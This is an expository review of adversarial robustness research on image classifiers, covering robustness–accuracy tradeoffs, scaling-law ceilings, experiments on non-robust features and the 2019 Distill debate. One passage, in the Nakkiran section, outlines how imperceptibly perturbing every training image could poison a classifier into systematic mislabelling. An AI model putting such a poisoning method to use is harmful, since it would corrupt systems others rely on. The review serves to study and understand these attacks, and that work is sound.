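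The RobustBench results for one network design, WideResNet-28-10, show how far this goes. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added half a million unlabelled photographs and reached 89.69% standard and 59.53% robust accuracy. By 2023 others had replaced photographs with images from generative models, and 20 million of those took the same design to 92.44% and 67.31%. The ordinary version has 94.78% standard accuracy. A gap of roughly ten points, as TRADES had left on a slightly deeper network without extra data, had shrunk to little more than two. (With the caveat from above, that the ordinary version got none of the extra images.)

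This is good evidence that most of the accuracy loss reported in 2018 was not inherent to CIFAR-10 at this perturbation budget. It also suggests that the observation of Tsipras and colleagues is part of a broader pattern in which adversarial training helps accuracy with very few training images, hurts it with tens of thousands, and hurts it much less with tens of millions.

More training images do not always help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Late in adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time. In ordinary training, test accuracy hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the network was memorising the hard images. Removing those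 images improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training.

### Do the classes leave room?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that images with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They found that the closest such pair in CIFAR-10 has an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.21, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. If every such pair is more than twice the limit apart, an image attacked within that limit is always closer to its original than to any image of another class, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest original cannot be fooled. They blamed the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on training methods, which produce networks that either change their outputs too abruptly between nearby images or generalise poorly.

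The gap between photographs supports only an existence argument, since the rule needs the correct labels of the test images. A deeper problem is that random points in high dimensions tend to be far apart. In the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, a sample of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no two closer than 4, over sixty times the budget. Yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on fresh inputs from the same distribution. The measured gap between photographs therefore doesn't settle whether a classifier can be both. Concluding that one can requires assuming that the classes themselves, including all the photographs nobody has taken, are as well separated as the samples.

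The competing explanation is that accurate models use predictive patterns that robust models must ignore. This fits the steady decline in accuracy as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget lets the attacker alter more patterns. It also fits the large accuracy gap on CIFAR-100, where telling similar classes apart may depend on finer detail. Both facts are weak evidence, though, because a need for more training data could also explain them. Robust learning needs more data as the budget grows, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10.

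A more direct hint comes from a RobustBench entry that combines the outputs of a robust WideResNet-70-16 and an ordinary ResNet-152. The combination has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the best robust WideResNet-70-16 alone. The ordinary network evidently picks up something useful that the robust one lacks, but this could come from its different design and training data as well as from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a different kind of experiment to show that non-robust features exist and predict labels on real test images.

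### What scale has bought

On ImageNet, standard and robust accuracy have risen together as networks and datasets grew. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then using full-size images and three-step attacks only for a short final stage. A medium-sized network trained on ImageNet alone had 73.0% standard accuracy and 52.5% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD. A larger one had 74.8% and 54.7%. Training the larger network on a superset of ImageNet for the same number of steps raised its standard accuracy by another point and its robust accuracy by 1.4 points, so more varied data helped even without longer training. A network with a billion weights, trained on over a billion web images, reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best network, which used about a twelfth of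 the computation, had reached 78.9% and 59.6%.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked where this road ends for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights $N$ and the number of images $D$. For images of perfect quality it is

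$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. The formula proved useful for planning. It showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their datasets, and a network less than a third the size of the previous champion's, trained with about the same computation, beat it by a point.

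Its long-range forecast, based on the estimate of $E$, was that robust accuracy would not exceed about 90%, however much data or computation was used. Getting close to that limit would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The forecast deserves some caution because it extrapolates from 74% to 90% and, in particular, is based on a single family of networks. A second formula, which treated image quality differently, gave a similar $E$ (0.52 against 0.48).

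### When the attack changes the picture

The ceiling would be puzzling if people could always classify the perturbed images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether they can. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified those attacked images, and the three people also classified the unmodified versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling from the scaling law. GPT-4's is 85.31%.

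By that figure, the three people got about 64% of the difficult images right. This was 25% below their score on the same images before the attack, which was therefore between 85% and 89%. So they misread 11% to 15% of these small, blurry pictures even without an attack, and that part of the ten-point shortfall has nothing to do with robustness. The attack accounts for the rest. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because too few of the four raters could still recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made a horse, for example, look like something else.

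The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured doesn't rule out a conflict between robustness and human judgment. No CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer lies within the perturbation budget of a photograph of a horse, but a synthetic image within that budget can look like a deer. A classifier that still labeled the image "horse" would count as robust but would disagree with people who see a deer.

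Robust accuracy measures how often a network's answer matches the original label, which agrees with human judgement only while the image still shows the original object. At 44% robust accuracy, this distinction hardly mattered, because most of a network's errors were real mistakes. At 74%, more than a quarter of the remaining errors are on images that the raters could not reliably recognise either. A score of 100% would be a fault, because the network would be giving the original label even to images that people can no longer reliably recognise.

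The evidence comes from a small panel of three colleagues who knew what the study was about. The 90.46% figure also does not measure how people would fare against an attacker targeting them, because AutoAttack optimised its perturbations to fool the network. With the 727 invalid images removed, the network scores 79.49% and the humans average 96.46%, a gap of 17 points on images whose content people can still make out. But the list of invalid images is specific to this network, and an attack on a different one would make different images invalid.

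## Training on features that people cannot see

To find out whether ordinary networks use patterns that people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues made altered versions of the CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet training sets. They trained networks on these in the ordinary way and measured how accurately the networks classified the original test images. If only one kind of pattern in a training set predicts the labels, then whatever the network gets right on the test images must come from that kind of pattern.

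### What counts as a feature

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. One feature might measure how furry the object is, and another might be a weighted sum of pixels that nobody has a word for. A feature is ρ-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho,$$

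which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. (If it tends the other way round, then $-f$ is useful.) It is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays useful after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

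A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can push its average correlation with the label below zero, which turns it into evidence for the wrong class.

In the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, with an attack budget of 0.06, the strong feature $x_1$ is 0.9-useful and 0.84-robustly useful. A single weak feature is only 0.03-useful, and the attack lowers that to −0.03. The average of all 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1, is about 0.95-useful, and the attack lowers that to −0.95. The most useful of these three features is therefore non-robust.

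In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take the features to be the activations in the representation layer. Standard training lowers a loss that depends only on how useful the features are, so it does not favor a visible feature such as fur over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

Human vision enters the formulas only through the choice of $\Delta$, so people presumably do not rely on patterns that the allowed perturbations can reverse. However, a feature could survive every allowed perturbation and still mean nothing to a person.

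### A training set made from a robust network's features

In the first experiment, the researchers wanted to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and see whether standard training would then produce a robust network. Nobody can edit these features directly, so the researchers used a robust network as a filter.

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer design) at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
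2. Take a training image $x$ with its label $y$, say a frog, and pick another training image $x_0$ at random, say a ship.
3. Change the pixels of the ship by gradient descent until the robust network represents it almost as it represents the frog. With $g$ for the function from an image to its representation, this means minimising $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over $x_r$, starting from $x_r = x_0$.
4. After 1,000 steps of ℓ2 length 0.1, save the altered ship with the label "frog".
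5. Do this for every training image, then train a new network on the saved images by standard training.

Matching the representations keeps the robust network's features as useful as they were. Starting from a random image is meant to make all other features useless. The altered picture may still contain the ship's fragile patterns, but the ship was chosen independently of the label, so those patterns are uncorrelated with the label on average. This relies on gradient descent not changing the features it isn't optimising, which the researchers assumed but could not check.

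They also ran a control that used a standard network instead of the robust one in step 3. The image made with the robust network comes to look like the frog, while the one made with the standard network still looks like the original ship, even though that network now represents it as a frog.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
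|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Made with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Made with the standard network (control) | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way on the robust set withstood about half of the attacks at the smaller budget, while one trained on the original photographs withstood almost none. The control shows that the procedure itself does not confer robustness. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images did not simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

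The 48% is still well below the 82% of adversarial training. Part of the gap is ordinary failure to generalise, as the new network's robust accuracy at 0.25 was 77.33% on the images it had trained on and 62.49% on fresh images made in the same way. The remaining drop, to 48%, comes from moving to real photographs. Starting step 3 from random noise instead of a photograph made little difference to the robust set (84.10% standard accuracy and 48.27% robust accuracy at 0.25), but it cut the control's standard accuracy to 45.60%.

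### How robust the robust set makes a network

Later work has undermined the 48% figure. Ilyas and colleagues tested it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, and it barely changed. Both attacks rely on gradients, however, and Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that networks trained on this set have vanishing input gradients. Attacks that used no gradients, or that they adapted to the problem, defeated the networks once the perturbation was large enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also reports limited robustness under AutoAttack with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations.

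These later tests mostly concern larger perturbations than the original ones. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, seven times the budget behind the 48% figure. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment at several ℓ∞ budgets, which shows where the robustness runs out. Their network trained on a robust set had 84.5% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, against 3.7% for an ordinary network, but it fell to 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. (They aimed each attack at one chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack free to choose any, so all of these numbers are probably on the high side.)

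So the effect is real at small budgets, but the robust set is a poor substitute for adversarial training. To see what the new network had learned, Crawford and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 4 with that network as the filter. The resulting images looked like their starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. They interpret this to mean that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features, and that the network learns to use them again because nothing in standard training discourages it.

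The experiment does provide evidence that there is a training set on which ordinary training produces a network far harder to fool with small perturbations than ordinary training on photographs does. That is enough to refute the claim that gradient descent, or a particular network design, produces fragile classifiers regardless of the data.

### Wrong labels, right answers

A network trained on the control set, where a ship might be labelled "frog", still got 87.68% of ordinary test images right. But gradient descent could change the training images by any amount, so it may have left faint, visible traces of a frog in the ships. The second experiment therefore limits how much each image can change.

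1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images by standard training.
2. Assign each training image a target class $t$.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the network classify the image as $t$, with 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (3 for Restricted ImageNet).
4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network on the saved images by standard training, and test it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

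A perturbed image of a dog still looks like a dog to people, so its new label is wrong. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class $t$ in two ways. In the random version, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label by chance, and what the image visibly shows is unrelated to its label. In the fixed version, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so every dog is labeled "frog" and every truck is labeled "airplane". The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but the same rule is always wrong on the test set.

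Whether training on such data teaches a network anything about real frogs depends on why adversarial examples exist. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to published comments on the paper, contrasts two possibilities. In the first, a network puts a large weight on some quantity that carries no information about real photographs. Adversarial examples are then simply a defect, because an attacker can change the network's answer by slightly changing that quantity. A perturbation towards "frog" contains nothing that real frogs have, and a network trained on such perturbations would learn a pattern that is useless on the test set. In the second, the network is sensitive to the quantity because it predicts the label. A perturbation towards "frog" then contains something that photographs of frogs also contain, and a network that learns it will recognise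 some real frogs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and a network that had learned the visible rule of the fixed version ("dogs are frogs") would score close to zero. The networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, so it is unlikely that the original researchers had tuned their settings to quirks of the old test set. In their own replication, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% (random) and 33.4% (fixed) on CIFAR-10. The fixed score is ten points lower than the original but still far above zero.

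### Why the fixed targets matter

The version with random labels does not rule out that the network learns from features people can see. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a human-visible feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. The attacker cannot flip the feature's sign, so the feature is robust. With random labels, its correlation with the label starts at zero. But the attack pushes each image slightly towards its assigned class, which raises the correlation to 0.1, and a network could learn to tell cats from dogs from that correlation alone.

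Leakage of this kind cannot account for accuracy when the targets are fixed. Cats are now labelled "dog" and dogs "cat", so the feature starts with a correlation of −1 with the label, and the attack can only raise it to −0.9. A network that used the feature would mistake real cats for dogs and real dogs for cats. A network therefore has to overcome the visible features to get any accuracy above zero from the fixed set.

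The random version shows that standard attacks alter something in the image that carries real information about the classes, and that a network can learn from data that looks mislabelled to people. Only the fixed version supports the stronger conclusion that non-robust features are enough by themselves to classify new photographs, and that a network may use them even when a visible rule would fit the training labels just as well.

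The researchers tested the network trained on the fixed set against both possible rules. It gave the true class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the "next" class that the visible rule would predict for only 16.2%. They then rebuilt both training sets, using an adversarially trained network as the target of the attacks in step 3. A robust network does not respond to non-robust patterns, so perturbations against it should contain few of them. With fixed targets, accuracy on the ordinary test set fell to 5.8%, and the new network followed the visible rule on 65.5% of images. With random targets, accuracy was still 25.2%, well above guessing, which is roughly what one would expect if some visible information leaks in.

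The fixed version also closes a loophole in the definitions. A feature can be the sum of a robust signal that helps predict the label and a fragile signal unrelated to it. An attacker can overwhelm the sum by changing the fragile signal, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the label is robust. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their formulas allow this. But if all non-robust features were like this, the attack in step 3 would flip only the fragile signal, the network would learn to associate the robust signal with the wrong label, and it would fail on real photographs.

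The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 results because CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size and Restricted ImageNet does not. The class "dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the dataset. On a test set with those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below the 64.4% in the table. However, label frequencies probably did not push the network towards that answer. If the classes are in the order in which the paper lists them, the fixed rule gives the label "dog" only to insects, which make up about a tenth of the training images.

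The percentages also do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features. A classifier can reach 63.3% using these features alone, but this does not show that they supply two-thirds of the accuracy of a network trained on photographs, which can also use features such as fur and ears. The preference seen on the fixed set may not carry over unchanged to such a network either, because a hundred steps of PGD may give an image stronger non-robust features than a typical photograph of the target class has.

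### Transfer across five architectures

Like Tsipras and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues attributed transferability to different networks using the same non-robust features. If this is right, network designs that are better at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should also be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction on five designs (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50). For each design, they trained one network on the fixed-target CIFAR-10 set, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and recorded its accuracy on ordinary test images. They trained another on the original photographs and counted how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled it.

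The accuracies ranged from roughly 25% to 50% and the transfer rates from roughly 60% to 100%. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool with them. This also held when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. This test is stricter because a perturbation can cause an error just by disturbing a network, but making it classify an image as "frog" requires that both networks associate similar features with "frog".

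The test has only five data points, and one comes from a network with the same design as the source network. Similar designs might also respond alike to any odd input, useful or not. That would explain why attacks transfer between them, but it would not explain the accuracies, because the networks could score well on real photographs only if the patterns they learned from the perturbations also occur there. The test therefore links transfer to usefulness, which neither of the earlier experiments did.

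### Claims and non-claims

In the paper's introduction, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". They add in a footnote that their findings do not exclude other causes, and that Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. The explanation is therefore less complete than the quotation and the title make it sound.

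Engstrom and colleagues later clarified that adversarial examples can also be bugs that arise from overfitting to a limited sample or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Their claim was narrower than the original paper's title suggests. They argued that fixing every such bug would still leave a network vulnerable as long as it relied on useful non-robust features.

They also did not claim that the dataset alone makes networks fragile. The data may contain useful non-robust features that a given network never learns, and perhaps only certain network designs can learn the ones that cause fragility. The robust set shows only that no ingredient of ordinary training makes a network fragile on every dataset. It does not show how much each ingredient contributes to fragility on the unmodified photographs that people normally use.

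## The 2019 Distill discussion

Ilyas and colleagues published their paper on 6 May 2019, and researchers soon disagreed about what its experiments meant. *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited several of them to test the work and comment on it. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published that August, contains six comments and the original team's reply to each. Chris Olah ran and edited the exchange, and Ludwig Schubert assembled the replies.

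Robustness results are especially prone to failed replication, because the researchers who build a defence also choose the attack that tests it, and they can easily pick a weak one without noticing. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, two commenters who were sceptical at first, each wrote new code for the experiment in which a network learns from perturbed images with wrong labels, and both reproduced the effect. Goh used ℓ2 attacks with random and fixed targets, while Nakkiran used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with fixed targets and found that the effect survived many changes of settings. No commenter reported a failed replication, so the argument was mostly about interpretation.

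Participants used "World 1" for the case where adversarial examples are bugs of a particular trained network, and "World 2" for the case where they exploit features that really predict the label.

### How much the random labels leak

The attack leaves a faint visible trace of the target class in each image of the random-target set, and a network trained on that set could learn partly from this trace. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated how much accuracy a network could gain from it.

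Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores as features. Each score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the worst perturbation's effect can be calculated exactly, without relying on an attack that might be too weak. Goh used two alternative tests of robustness. The first required that a feature's correlation with at least one class not turn negative under any ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.25. The second required that the classifier's answer stay the same throughout that radius for at least 80% of test images. The ten scores passed both tests. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the wrong-label sets, using only these ten scores, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

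A classifier that used only robust features got 23.5% right after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Guessing would give 10%, so robust features help a little in the random-target version and push accuracy below chance in the fixed-target one.

Goh described the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the 88% seems to come from the wrong dataset. Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10, which Goh used. (Goh's 44% for the fixed version is the correct CIFAR-10 figure.) The features Goh tested can therefore match more than a third of the random version's accuracy, rather than the roughly one quarter that the comment implies.

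Goh pointed out that the 23.5% is also a weak lower bound, because the features of a robust deep network might recover more. However, Goh certified the features as robust only to perturbations of length up to 0.25, and those in the training set could be twice as long. Some of the leaked features might therefore not be robust to the longer perturbations.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that leakage occurs and said it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target set. Goh agreed that this set provided stronger evidence, and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy of models trained on it.

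### Contaminated features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such a feature might look like, and searched among linear features because their robustness has an exact formula. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear feature with weights $a$, scaled to have variance 1, is

$$f(x) = \frac{a^{\top}x}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}, \qquad \|a\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}.$$

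An attacker adds a perturbation δ of size at most ε. Since $f$ is linear,

$$y\,f(x+\delta) = y\,f(x) + \frac{y\,a^{\top}\delta}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}.$$

The last term does not depend on the image, apart from the sign of its label. By choosing δ to suit that sign, the attacker can always lower the term to $-\varepsilon\|a\|_*/\|a\|_\Sigma$. Here $\|a\|_*$ is the length of the weight vector if the budget is ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights if it is ℓ∞. The feature's robust usefulness is therefore

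$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}.$$

This is the ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that is the same for every image. For an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is ε divided by the standard deviation of the data along the direction $a$. Directions in which photographs hardly vary are therefore the easiest for an attacker to exploit.

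Goh measured how useful and how robust the principal directions of variation were in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Directions with fine patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and fragile. Goh could make useful, fragile features only by combining directions. One way is to add up many fragile and nearly useless directions, each with the sign that matches the label, as in the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues. The other is to mix a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, which Goh called contamination.

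A small example shows why contamination is a problem for the definition. Let $x_1$ have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and let $x_2$ have standard deviation 0.01 and no relation to the label. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, $x_1$ alone has a robust usefulness of $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. The feature $x_1 + 100x_2$, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.57 but a penalty of about 7.1, so its robust usefulness is about −6.5. Ilyas and colleagues' definition therefore classifies it as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from $x_1$, which the attacker can barely change.

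Ilyas and colleagues conceded this loophole. Goh, too, noted that their fixed-target experiment can distinguish contaminated features from genuinely useful ones, even though the definition cannot.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to build adversarial examples that belong to World 1. Standard PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient probably mixes real information about the class with directions specific to the network. For example, if photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds, perturbing a photograph of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer.

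To remove the shared information, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical to the target network $f$ except for their random starting weights. The modified attack then looks for a perturbation that minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big],$$

where $t$ is the target class, $y$ is the true class, and $f_i$ are the ten other networks. The first term is low when $f$ gives the wrong answer $t$. The second is low when the other networks still give the right one. A perturbation that changed a pattern all the networks use would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to find a weakness that only $f$ has.

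Nakkiran then checked whether these examples fooled a ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. He also rebuilt the fixed-target training set with them and trained a network on it.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Gets the same wrong answer from a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on the examples | Agreement with the visible (shifted) rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
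| Modified attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified attack, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified examples fool their target network almost every time, but they hardly transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learns the visible rule that every dog is a "frog", and almost nothing that helps it classify real photographs. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

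Crawford and colleagues reproduced the construction in 2026 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16/255 and tested how fragile these examples are. They applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training the target network. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferable examples kept theirs 3.9% of the time and reverted to the original image's label 85.7% of the time, as one would expect of a blind spot in a single network.

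Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They thought it strengthened their account of transferability, since the perturbations that did not transfer also contained nothing a new network could learn. Their comparison of five network designs had linked how well a design learned from perturbations to how often it was fooled by them. When they added Nakkiran's training set to the comparison, it fell on the same trend line.

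Ilyas et al.'s argument that networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones was weaker. In their fixed-target experiment, the trained network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the class predicted by the visible features 16.2% of the time. Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD found a smaller difference under ℓ2, and under ℓ∞ the network gave the class predicted by the visible features more often than the true class. It still scored 23.7% on the true labels, which is too high for a network that relied on visible features alone, so the non-robust features are present. Which kind a network prefers evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

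Nakkiran also argued that the original experiment implied a security risk. Shifting every label in the fixed-target set back by one class restores the correct labels, and a network trained on that set should then give answers that are shifted back by one class. An attacker who changed every CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly (ℓ2 0.5) could therefore make the resulting classifier call cats birds and dogs deer about 43.7% of the time, even though every training label was correct.

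### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's other example has no fragile patterns in the data. Each CIFAR-10-sized image is either entirely white (every value +1) or entirely black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that adds up the values can tell white from black even if an attacker shifts every value by nearly 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Nakkiran argues that the network first learns the simple rule and then has to fit the wrong labels. It can do so only by giving different answers to white squares that differ only in faint noise, and a function that changes its answer over such short distances is easy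 to attack. The wrong labels create exceptions to the rule, and the network can memorise them only because the noise makes the white squares different from one another.

The example shows that overfitting alone can make a network fragile, but not how much of an ordinary photograph classifier's fragility comes from overfitting.

Nakkiran had to set aside the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which he called "vacuous", to say that this data has no non-robust features. Under that definition, any function can be a feature. For a robust feature, such as the average brightness of a square, one can therefore define a second feature that equals it on every image the data can contain and has the opposite sign on all others. The two are equally useful on real data. But an attacker can reverse the second feature by moving one value just past the 0.1 noise limit, which produces an image the data cannot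 contain. One can do the same with any dataset that has a robust feature, so one learns nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has non-robust features.

This objection does not apply to the experiments, because they concern functions that networks learn rather than every function one could write down. The drawback is that "non-robust feature" describes a dataset together with a kind of network, not the dataset alone. Engstrom and colleagues did not directly answer the charge of vacuity, though they agreed with Goh that their framework needs a more precise notion of a feature.

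### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these unaltered images with the first model's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

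In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network to classify MNIST digits (99.1% accuracy) and used it to label images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing images and these digit labels, correctly classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits, and 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of the digits.

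Wallace explained the wrong-label experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as distillation, which means training one network to copy another by learning from its outputs. Even a trained network's wrong answers carry information about the network. On this reading, the experiments are another case of copying a network from its errors, and the new network does well on real photographs because the original did.

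Engstrom and colleagues replied with three arguments.

- Their experiment worked when the new network had a different design from the old one, so the new network could not simply have recovered the old one's weights. It could only have copied the features that the old network uses, and that was their own hypothesis. Copying would not help on real photographs unless those features predict real labels. In Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment, a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a new network can learn that real association from the mistake.
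- Another version of the distillation reading is that enough examples labelled consistently with a network will reveal its decision rule, whatever the examples are. This works for a linear classifier, where slightly more random points than there are input values are enough. Deep networks are far more flexible, and an earlier attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise had failed.
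- Nakkiran's modified examples are a direct counterexample. The original network classifies nearly all of them as their assigned labels, just as it does ordinary adversarial examples. If consistent labels were enough to copy a network, training on them should have worked, and it gave 2.5%.

The last argument refutes the claim that consistent labels are always enough. It is less decisive against distillation in general, because Nakkiran's attack also pushes ten other networks towards the true class. The attack may strengthen ordinary evidence for "dog" in an image labelled "frog", so that a network trained on the image learns the visible rule more firmly than it would with a neutral perturbation.

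Wallace's experiments cannot show that visible features explain the fixed-target result. His images were unperturbed, and the features in them included ones people can see, such as a green background. In the fixed-target set, such features point to the wrong class. The remaining disagreement is mostly about wording. Both sides think that the new network acquires the old one's features, and Engstrom and colleagues add that some of those features are real patterns in photographs that people cannot see.

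### Fine detail, fog and noise

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are one instance of a broader, familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that hold in the training data but fail when conditions change. Their main evidence came from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which Gilmer co-wrote.

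Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly and make up the broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves make up the finest detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images from which they had removed all but the highest frequencies. These images look blank to people unless the contrast is amplified, but the classifiers still got about 50% right across 1,000 classes. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%. This is evidence, without any adversarial attack, that photographs contain useful patterns people do not notice.

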